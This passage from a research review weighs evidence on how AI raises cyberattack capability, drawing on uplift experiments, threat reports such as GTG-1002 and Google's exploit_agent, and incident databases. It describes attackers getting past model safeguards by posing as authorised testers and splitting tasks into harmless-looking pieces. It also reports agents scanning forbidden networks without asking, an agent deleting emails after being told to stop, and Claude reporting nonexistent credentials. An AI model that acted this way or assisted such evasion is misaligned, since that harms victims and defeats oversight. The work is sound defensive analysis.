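The retest had no volunteers, so it did not measure uplift. RAND infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, which is plausible because the instructions needed no expertise, but a novice might choose the wrong target or fail to notice a frozen process. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly cleaned up after an attack, but some of the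 times and costs may also be lower than they would be on a fresh target.

The models were newer than those in the trial, and they could act on their own, whereas a chatbot's user has to copy each command, run it and paste the output back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these two changes by giving people and agents the same models. At a 24-hour university competition with 17 new puzzles, 41 participants could use a chat assistant built on three Claude models. Agents built on those models attempted the same puzzles without human help.

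The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours of running time and for less than $100. Many participants, by contrast, slowly relayed text between the model and the computer. They typically ran what the assistant suggested and replied with the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of its commands after review. Many pasted in a whole puzzle and asked the assistant to solve it. When participants added something, it was usually knowledge, with the stronger players telling the assistant what they had noticed and which approach looked promising.

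The agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and most participants were undergraduates, so second place does not mean that the agent matched professional hackers. The score also depended heavily on the model, as the same agent scored only 1,100 points with Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three models. But the comparison supports the view that RAND's novices did badly partly because they had to carry out the attack by hand.

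### Novices with AI-written code

A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on code written by others. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested whether code from mid-2025 models could serve the same purpose. They designed eight tasks that a novice might realistically attempt and had experts check that each step was feasible. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet.

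With the code, participants got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent range: 0.16 to 1.71). The result is statistically significant because the range excludes zero, but the true gain could be small. The code group also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, gave a less certain result. It estimated a 59 percent chance, with a range of 46 to 72 percent, that a random participant with the code would do better than one without it. If the code made no difference, the chance would be 50 percent. Eight tasks are few for this kind of analysis, so the two results do not really conflict.

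The result also fits with RAND's trial. Che and colleagues counted steps, whereas RAND mainly measured completed attacks, and AI can help a novice get one step further without helping them finish. Counting steps also makes small effects easier to detect, because it captures the progress of participants who get stuck halfway. But the completion rate is more useful for estimating how many more attacks will succeed, because an attacker who gets one step further and then gives up has usually stolen nothing.

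Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be regression to the mean, because someone who does unusually badly on one attempt is likely to do better on the next, whatever tools they have. The study also found that existing refusals did little to prevent this kind of help.

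### Penetration testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 40 people who had experience in penetration testing, which is attacking a client's systems with permission and reporting the weaknesses. The researchers paired participants with similar experience, then randomly chose one person from each pair to receive AI. Pairing makes it less likely that one group ends up with most of the experts, which is a real risk when each group has only 20 people.

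Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network from the outside. They knew only one address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. A firewall separated the outer zone, which contained the internet-facing machines, from an office network, an operations network and a core network. The AI group used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing.

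Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it between 1 and 8 points for severity. The AI group averaged 66 points and 15.3 valid findings, compared with 27 points and 5.6 findings for the control group. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 2,500 experiments.

How far an attack gets matters more to an attacker than the number of findings. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer zone, but 13 of the 20 people with AI found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. That difference of 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way, is clearly more than chance. Because the difference was so large, 40 people were enough here, whereas 157 were too few to settle the question in RAND's trial.

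The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because testers who normally work with AI may do worse when they suddenly lose it than testers who never relied on it. The best individual score was 158 points without AI and 135 with it. Two people in the control group entered the internal network through its gateway, a route that nobody with AI managed to use. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 came in through the same application, so attackers who use the same model may tend to attack in similar ways.

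#### Where the agent failed alone

The researchers also ran the agent without a person, with the same model and time limit. It produced 22 valid findings and 76 points, more than the average participant with AI, but it never got inside. It kept working on a web publishing system called SeaCMS. One participant's agent had also stalled on SeaCMS, until the participant told it to switch to the application that most of the others used to get in. When another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it got in. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

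These cases suggest that people helped by deciding when to persist and when to try something else. But the comparison with the agent is weak because the researchers ran the agent only once. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, so an agent as good as a person with AI would have had a 35 percent chance of failing a single run. A stronger model might also have gone further alone. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's first two ranges unaided, though it started inside those networks.

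AI also made participants more likely to test machines outside the permitted area. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the control group made 8, although four people made 87 percent of the AI group's attempts. Sometimes the agent found a new network and began testing it without asking. In one case, it offered a forbidden network as an option and treated the participant's choice as permission. This behavior might matter even to a criminal who doesn't care about permission, because each unnecessary machine the software touches gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

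#### How practitioners use AI

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for this work in the previous year. Of these users, 9 percent relied mainly on a chatbot and 54 percent relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code. So by late 2026, these practitioners no longer typically relied on chatbots like those in RAND's trial.

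Among the users, 87 percent said that a person had to intervene at least sometimes. In the work that follows a break-in, such as moving deeper into a network, 82 percent of respondents used AI in more than a quarter of cases, but only 38 percent thought it could do the work with little or no human checking. Even if AI could do the whole job, 85 percent would keep a person involved, most often to control risk and keep the test within its permitted limits. Criminals have less reason to worry about risk or permitted limits, so they may not share this preference.

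The respondents were volunteers from security communities and their contacts, and 96 percent of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the figures probably overstate how common AI use is among penetration testers.

### Who gains most

The studies differ in so many ways that their effects do not form a trend.

| Study | Who took part | AI | Task | Effect |
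|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | 2025 chatbots | Three attack chains | Mostly not significant; on the easiest chain, +18 points for novices and +5 for technical people |
| RAND retest | No volunteers | Claude Code with 4.6-generation models | The same challenges | All solved, each in under an hour; uplift not measured |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code from mid-2025 models | Eight short tasks | +0.88 steps |
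| Yu and colleagues | 40 people with penetration-testing experience | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Simulated company network | 13 of 20 got inside with AI, 3 of 20 without |

Experienced people with an agent showed the largest effect, but it is unclear whether their experience or the agent caused it. Data from the training company Hack The Box point towards experience. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported results from a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less-skilled teams did worse with agents. The two novice studies suggest the opposite. But the agents were not randomly assigned, and an elite team that enters with an agent may have spent weeks building it.

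None of the controlled experiments gave novices an agent, although RAND's retest suggests that the largest change since 2025 may have come from agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate, who was also one of the two researchers, as she learned to hack with an agentic framework. The framework gave her an overview and a structure to start from, much like the onboarding effect in RAND's trial, but a study of one person with no control group cannot show how much other beginners would gain.

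## What AI companies and security firms report seeing

Uplift experiments show what people could do with AI under conditions that researchers choose. The public learns how attackers actually use AI mainly from threat intelligence, which is published by organisations that each see a different part of an attack.

### How a threat report comes about

Suppose the criminal who attacked the freight company had used a commercial AI model to break in and move through the network. The model's provider would have the fullest record of what the AI did, including each instruction from the criminal and each command from the model. The record would also show much of what happened on the freight company's machines, because the attack software sends results back to the model. The provider would not see what the criminal did by hand or with another provider's model.

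The freight company would hold its own telemetry and any files the intruder left behind. It might hire an incident responder, a firm that investigates break-ins and can look for the same traces at other clients. Google owns one such firm, Mandiant, whose *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Companies that sell security software also collect logs from the computers they protect. A government agency may have few logs of its own and rely on what victims and companies share.

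A provider's investigation often starts when a classifier, which is software that scores requests for signs of misuse, raises an alarm. An investigator then reads the account's history, looks for related accounts and decides whether to ban them. An incident responder usually starts with a victim and works backwards, and can tell that AI was used only if the attacker left evidence of it, such as a prompt inside a piece of malware or a server full of agent software.

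Each publisher decides what to count. A criminal who uses three accounts to break into 40 companies could appear as three banned accounts, one campaign or 40 victims, so nobody can add up the figures from different reports. Publishers also don't name most victims, and they leave out cases they understand too poorly to describe.

### AI added to familiar attacks

Until late 2025, most published cases were AI-assisted attacks. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024, a total that included scams and propaganda as well as hacking. It knew they were using AI because they did so on its own service. Some Russian-speaking criminals had asked ChatGPT for help with password-stealing malware. When it refused openly malicious requests, they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI concluded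 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and it saw no sign that its models had given them new offensive abilities.

CrowdStrike described 2025 similarly, but it also saw 89 percent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" that year than in 2024, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, February 2026). These attackers use AI for purposes such as deceiving people, developing malware and spreading disinformation. One group used it to make phishing messages to Ukrainian speakers more believable. Another, which CrowdStrike linked to Chinese intelligence, used it to invent plausible consulting firms that approached former US government employees.

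The phrase "AI-enabled adversaries" describes the attackers, and it is unclear whether AI played a part in every attack counted. If a gang started using a chatbot to polish its messages in 2025, the total might include all its attacks that year, even those it carried out without AI. The 89 percent figure is also a growth rate, so it doesn't show how many attacks there were. A rise from 100 attacks to 189 would produce the same figure as a rise from 10,000 to 18,900.

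CrowdStrike's evidence of AI use also varies in strength. The LAMEHUG malware contained prompts for a language model, which is very direct evidence. A well-written phishing message is much weaker evidence, because a skilled writer might have produced it without a chatbot.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which AI had done far more of the work. It judged with high confidence that the group responsible, which it calls GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Even if a handful means five, the group succeeded against only about one in six of its targets.

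The attackers ran Claude Code inside their own agentic attack framework. They got past the model's safeguards by posing as employees of a security company doing authorised tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

People chose the targets, and the AI then did most of the hands-on work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, describes one intrusion in more detail. Claude scanned the victim's internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It adapted when it encountered systems the attackers had not anticipated. Finally, it gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the download to the attackers' machine.

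Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. For example, people approved the move from scanning to exploitation and the use of stolen credentials. The percentage may understate how much the attacks depended on people. If a model issues 10,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the person has done almost none of the work by volume, but the attack might have failed without those decisions.

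Claude also hindered the attackers by sometimes reporting credentials that did not work or presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, a script checks the answer and an invented password scores no points. A real attacker has no such script, and acting on a false result wastes time and may set off an alarm.

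Anthropic knew that AI was involved because it could read the group's sessions with Claude, which outsiders could not. Several security researchers criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can search for in their own logs. Without them, outsiders could not look for further victims or check the account. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

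These criticisms are fair, but they apply more to some claims than others. A model's provider is very well placed to know whether the model issued a command, but it can be less sure what share of the operation the model performed, because it cannot see work that the attackers did elsewhere.

### Anthropic's map of 832 banned accounts

One campaign cannot show how attackers typically use AI. Guru and colleagues therefore examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The sample leaves out banned accounts whose activity Anthropic could not describe in enough detail.

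Anthropic summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups specific techniques, such as guessing passwords, under 14 broader tactics, such as obtaining credentials. The analysis produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
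|---|---|
| Evading defences (all methods) | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people were preparing for an attack or making their tools harder to detect. The figure for collecting data may also include preparation, because attackers collect data after a break-in but can ask for a data-stealing program weeks before using it. A catalogue entry records the technique the AI helped with, but does not by itself show that the AI operated inside a victim's network. Although 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can run commands, that does not show it either, because many people use Claude Code just to write programs.

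Anthropic then gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat posed by the user, including intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second half.

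Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. If each half of the year contributed 416 accounts, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points, and the actual difference was about 23. A change in which accounts were included is harder to rule out. Suppose a provider writes up 500 accounts, and 165 of them (33 percent) are medium risk or higher. If it later stops writing up 200 of the crudest ones, the same 165 make up 55 percent of the remaining 300. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

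They also point to changes in what users asked for. Observations of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves. Automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent, while development of attack tools fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. This pattern fits a modest shift from preparation towards live attacks. The broad ranking of techniques barely changed, and the rise in risk scores was much larger than any of these shifts.

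The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Anthropic treats lateral movement as the best single marker of a high-risk attacker. The link may be partly circular, because the company says its scoring gives such activities the greatest weight.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor marker of risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. The group stood out because its software let the model choose and carry out one step after another. MITRE's catalogue had no entry for this kind of autonomy, so counting techniques would have missed the campaign's most important feature.

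Bans may also help explain why lateral movement is so rare in the sample. If a provider catches someone writing malware and closes the account, it never sees what that person would have asked for inside a victim's network. The 6.5 percent figure covers only detected users of one company's models, so the share among attackers in general could be higher or lower.

### Google's reports and the November threshold

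Google regularly publishes reports on attackers' use of AI, and it can draw on more kinds of evidence than most companies that do so. It sees misuse of its own Gemini models. It also investigates break-ins through Mandiant and tracks attackers' servers and malware, so it can find attacks that used other companies' models.

The cases published in the series changed quickly. In November 2025, Google reported its first examples of malware that called a language model while running, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The malware contained the code that contacted the models, so it clearly used AI. PROMPTSTEAL is Google's name for LAMEHUG, so a reader who sees both names might count the same malware twice. Google described this kind of malware as "still nascent".

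In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools. It saw AI mainly saving them time on target research, deception and malware development. By 11 May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". One attacker had used AI to help find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. Google gave no figure for "industrial-scale", so the phrase is better evidence of how its analysts saw the trend than of how large it was.

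The September report contained a clearer example of an AI-run attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions to make a group of agents. The agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours, handling errors and changing network addresses without an operator. Mandiant investigators traced the campaign, so the evidence came from an actual break-in. The intrusion took place in the second quarter of 2026, according to CyberInsider, so the public learned of it at least two months later.

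The headline of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* gives the conclusion of John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst. This is a sensible assumption for defenders, but it is little help in measuring how much attackers use AI, because it counts an attacker who translates one email with a chatbot the same as GTG-1002.

#### What happened without a human

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Its analysts had found attackers using language models to find a vulnerability, write an exploit and gain access with it, without human involvement. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case her group had identified of attackers automating all three steps.

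The main evidence was an attacker's server containing a system that Google called exploit_agent. The system monitored widely used web software for new patches, compared the code before and after each one, inferred what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the server also held victims' data, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Russian-language comments in the code suggested that a Russian speaker had built or operated the system.

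Finding the attacker's own software provides strong evidence that AI was involved and of how the attack worked, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeded. The presence of victim data suggests that some break-ins worked, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the failures.

Someone still had to build the system that worked "without a human", connect it to AI models and set it running, and a person may have chosen the French targets. The vulnerabilities were not zero-days, because the software's makers had already issued patches. The automation is still a serious change for defenders. Customers once had some days to install a patch, but a machine may now be able to use the information in it to attack them within hours.

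exploit_agent automated the break-in, a step that AISI's ranges skipped. Investigators also found scripts on the server for exploring a network, guessing passwords and keeping access, but scripts can run without an AI making decisions. The evidence supports Vanderlee's narrower description better than Otto's headline, which calls this the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

Google cited several other cases alongside exploit_agent:

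- Attackers used the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia.
- A group linked to China was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.
- In August, attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile target lists for a campaign against hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, a print-management program.

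The PaperCut campaign is the best evidence of scale among these cases. The Chinese group's framework is mainly evidence of intent, since Google described it as still under construction.

Google also reported that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a common language for websites, patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October. Google judged that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with about 11 per month earlier in 2026 and eight per month in 2025, but these counts do not show how many of the zero-days AI found or exploited. According to Otto, the agentic tools also left conspicuous traces because they worked quickly rather than stealthily, which would make attacks like these easier to discover than a careful human intrusion.

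### The Swiss cases

National agencies also reported victims in their own countries in November 2026. On 24 November, the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced Switzerland's first confirmed cases. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which exploit easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities, and try another familiar method when one is blocked.

The agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the first figures two days later. Four of the five confirmed attacks had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that there were no major outages and that the smaller companies among the victims came forward voluntarily.

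Four of the five attacks reported to the Swiss agency succeeded, but the actual success rate of AI agents could be far below 80 percent. A company that discovers an intruder has a reason to call the authorities, while one whose firewall blocks an agent may mistake the attack for one of thousands of automated scans. If agents had attacked 500 Swiss organisations and broken into four, the agency could have received the same reports.

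Even the basic count changed. The advisory had said that every known attack succeeded, but this was no longer true two days later, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) noted that the agency had not explained the change. On 2 December, Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported a new official total of ten institutions in four sectors, with three successful attacks. In one of them, attackers stole data on about 8,000 users at a university. The agency must have reclassified an attack or counted a different set of them, because the number of successes fell from four to three as cases accumulated.

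The agency officially confirmed that AI agents were involved in the Swiss cases, but its advisory does not explain how it established this, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence. The agency says it shares technical indicators for detecting these tools with infrastructure operators, so it presumably recognised some of their traces. It named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of available tools, but did not say that the attackers had used either.

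Agencies elsewhere described similar attacks. The Hacker News reported that Italy's national incident-response team had directly observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Each action looked like normal traffic, and only the actions' order, frequency and origin revealed the attack. In Britain, some of the attacks that prompted the NCSC's warning took internet-facing services offline, while others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents.

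### The Indian payment cases

In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments at financial firms and payment processors. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported that the attackers mostly changed business records or approval relationships rather than attacking the payment systems directly. The ordinary payment process then sent out the money without raising an alert.

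CERT-In did not disclose the total loss or name the attackers. Another Indian agency, which coordinates cybercrime investigations, described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. It said the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured systems, so these attacks also began with familiar weaknesses.

The AI's role is much less clear. In one financially motivated campaign, CERT-In found that agentic tools had cut the time between initial access and final impact from days to a few hours. It also attributed a wave of attacks on financial firms to a group called Crafty Falcon, which it linked to four named frameworks, including ARTEX and PentAGI. Identifiable tools are reasonable evidence that agents took part in an intrusion, but they do not show whether an agent or a person worked out which business record to change. That step required understanding how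 the victim company approved payments.

CERT-In's own searches for attackers found agentic frameworks in several other sectors, including government and research. The agents looked for exposed systems, adapted exploits for known vulnerabilities and used valid credentials to move deeper into networks. These findings describe what the agents did more directly than the payment cases do, but they do not include a count of victims.

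### The stages that AI carries out

AI is most visible at the start of an intrusion. Before an attack, attackers use it to write malware and phishing messages and to help hide malicious code. In the AI-run attacks of 2026, agents also scanned for exposed systems and got in by exploiting known vulnerabilities or weak passwords. This work suits an agent that can try many targets with little effort, because it can fail at one company and move on to the next.

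Fewer published cases show attackers using AI once they are inside a network. Agents harvested credentials in the campaign Google reported in September, and GTG-1002 used AI for credential access and lateral movement. CERT-In found agents looking for ways to gain greater privileges. But only 54 of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's sample used AI for lateral movement, and privilege escalation made up 2.4 percent of its observations. AISI's ranges mainly tested these middle stages, so the strongest laboratory results concern the part of an intrusion with the least public evidence of AI use.

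Cases in which AI completed the objective are rarer still. Claude prepared GTG-1002's stolen files, but a person directed the final download. In India, attackers obtained money, though the agents' part in the last step is uncertain. None of these cases shows an AI system running an extortion from the break-in to the ransom payment, damaging industrial equipment, or carrying out a long, quiet espionage operation without human direction. That kind of espionage is also the attack investigators would be least likely to find.

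## Incident counts, breach statistics and surveys of practitioners

Threat reports describe individual attacks in detail, but they can't show how common such attacks are. The available numbers come from databases of published AI attacks, general breach statistics that don't record AI use, and surveys of victims and security firms. These sources disagree widely, mostly because they count different things over different periods.

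### The *AI Hacking Incidents* ledger

The security writer Daniel Miessler built *AI Hacking Incidents* to find out how much attackers really use AI, as he explained in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). Each entry is one operation that a model provider, security firm, government or news outlet has publicly described. A campaign against 30 organisations and a single faked phone call each count as one entry.

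The ledger also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. In the table below, "AI did attack work" combines 25 attacks that AI systems ran on their own and 67 that they ran semi-autonomously.

| Year | Entries | AI did attack work | AI assisted a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 67 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 98 |

2026 has more than twice as many entries as 2025, even without its last six weeks. Attacks in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98. Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself rose from 13 to 79, or from 16 to 45 percent of the total. The second group accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

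This fits the threat reports, which describe attackers moving from chatbots to agents over the same period. But it does not independently confirm them, because many of the ledger's entries come from those reports.

The early years are also a poor baseline. All five entries for 2023 and at least ten of the 27 for 2024 involve faked voices, images or video. One of these is a fake kidnapping call, in which nobody broke into a computer. Five other 2024 entries, almost a fifth of that year's total, are state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named in a single announcement that February.

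Miessler assembled the ledger in the autumn of 2026, when recent reports were probably easier to find than old ones. That would make the growth look faster than it was. Reporting delays have the opposite effect, because some attacks from October and November will not become public until 2027.

#### What the evidence grades mean

The ledger gives each entry one of three grades:

- **Confirmed** (146 entries): an organisation close to the case, such as the model provider or the main investigator, has direct evidence of AI use.
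- **Strong** (110 entries): a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces the attacker left, such as comments in the code that a language model appears to have written.
- **Suspected** (33 entries): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or rests on the attacker's own claim.

About half of the entries are confirmed. The grade covers only the evidence that AI was used, so a confirmed attack may have failed or done little harm. For example, the ledger lists as confirmed an April 2024 attempt to deceive staff at the password company LastPass by imitating their chief executive's voice.

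Of the 289 entries, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database. A single publisher can still have strong evidence. Only Anthropic could read GTG-1002's sessions with Claude, so no second organisation could have published the same evidence. But if a lone publisher misjudges a case, nobody else can contradict it. Miessler acknowledges that the ledger has missed some attacks and got others wrong.

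He also runs an index of open-source agentic offensive frameworks, which covered 154 of them in mid-November 2026. Twenty-six attacker groups had used 14 of the frameworks in real attacks, and seven were linked to confirmed breaches. More than 90 percent had no public record of criminal or state use, although investigators can only list a framework if they recognise its traces.

### Databases with other rules

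The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems of every kind. Its entry numbers had passed 1,800 by late October 2026, but most entries have nothing to do with hacking. The hacking-related entries include accidents as well as attacks. Its *ai agent system developers* listing covers both hackers who reportedly used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems and an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails after she told it to stop.

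The same listing shows why it matters whether a reader counts incidents or reports. It has one entry for each of two Anthropic models that reportedly compromised real companies during security evaluations, with 16 reports under each. A reader who counted reports would get 32 instead of two.

Some entries describe incidents in which the AI's role is disputed. According to the AI Incident Database's *information security* page, researchers linked OpenAI agents to many malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems, a public library of software components. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages and closed new registrations for four days. OpenAI confirmed that someone had used its platform but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages.

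The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles, which it summarises with AI. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it might. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies the GTG-1002 campaign as an incident because the attackers broke into some of their targets.

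Other cases fit this scheme less well. In OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the AI's autonomous attacks failed because they could not get past login checks. The attacker then broke in manually with conventional methods and stole data. Someone counting incidents by title would wrongly record this as a successful AI-run attack.

The monitor also has a looser standard of proof than *AI Hacking Incidents*. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) treats AI authorship of an exploit as confirmed by patterns in the code, including tutorial-style explanatory notes. Under the ledger's rules, such evidence is an inference and can be graded "strong" at most. Google also stopped the exploit before the attackers could use it on a large scale, so a database of completed attacks would leave the case out.

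Totals can differ greatly for this reason. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index on the software site GitHub, had more than 7,000 entries in May 2026, about 24 times the 289 in Miessler's ledger in November. It covers security problems with AI systems, so AI is often the target of the attack rather than the attacker's tool. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) tracks agents that escape their test environments, misuse credentials or otherwise act without authorisation, which can happen without an attacker. Neither source is designed to count AI hacking, so their totals are neither better nor worse estimates of it than Miessler's.

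### Breach and ransomware statistics

General breach statistics count attacks whether or not anyone knows that AI played a part. If AI were greatly increasing the number of successful attacks, the increase should eventually appear in these statistics, but they can't show what caused a change.

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the largest collections of breach data each year. According to *The Hacking Curve Just Went Vertical* (Coleman, 2026), Verizon's May 2026 report covered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. About 31 percent began with a software flaw and 13 percent with stolen credentials. Software flaws were the most common way in for the first time in 19 years.

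This is a real departure from the earlier pattern, but the timing makes frontier AI an unlikely main cause. Verizon's reports usually cover the year to the end of the previous October, so most of these breaches would have happened before Mythos Preview existed. Companies had also become slower to fix flaws, with the median time to patch one fully rising from 32 days to 43. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reported a related Verizon finding about flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of those detected on their systems, so attackers with the same skills and tools as before would have found more machines to exploit.

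The rise of software flaws is consistent with CSIS's figure that 82 percent of detected intrusions in 2025 used no malicious software. An attacker can exploit a flaw to get in and then use stolen logins and the victim's own administrative tools.

Verizon also found ransomware in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent a year earlier. IBM (2026) reported a similar rise, from 34 to 39 percent, in a survey of 602 breached organisations. If IBM's previous survey was about the same size, the margin of error on that difference is between five and six points, so chance could explain the rise. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Verizon's rise because its sample is much larger, but the mix of contributors to its data may have changed.

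Both figures are shares, so they don't show whether the number of ransomware attacks rose. Suppose there were 480 ransomware breaches in each of two years, while breaches of all kinds fell from 1,091 to 1,000. The ransomware share would still rise from 44 to 48 percent.

Direct counts of victims and insurance claims do not have this problem, but they have others. Many counts of ransomware victims rely on the websites where gangs name companies that have refused to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. Insurers hear only from policyholders, usually about losses too large for the victim to absorb, and claims rise when more companies buy insurance. A jump in either series would be a reason to check whether attacks have increased, but it could also come from a change in how victims pay ransoms or insure themselves.

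### The time from disclosure to exploitation

AI might also make attacks faster. In the autumn of 2026, the security firm Rapid7 reported that attackers were exploiting high-severity vulnerabilities in an average of three days. It also found that people still ran most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers' adoption of agents lagged behind the technology, so the short average alone is not evidence of AI-run attacks.

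Averages like this can make attackers look faster than they are. Suppose software makers disclose ten vulnerabilities on the same day. Attackers exploit five of them after one day and the other five after 61 days, so the true average is 31 days. An analyst who writes a report after two weeks will see only the first five and calculate an average of one day. Averages for the most recent vulnerabilities always have this problem, because the slow exploits have not happened yet.

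The speed of exploitation also matters less when companies patch slowly. If a company takes 43 days to install a patch and attackers have an exploit after three days, the company is exposed for 40 days. If AI cuts the attackers' preparation to three hours, the company is exposed for almost 43 days, about 7 percent longer. A company that patches within two days would be safe from the slower attackers but not from the faster ones, so the change increases risk most for companies that patch quickly.

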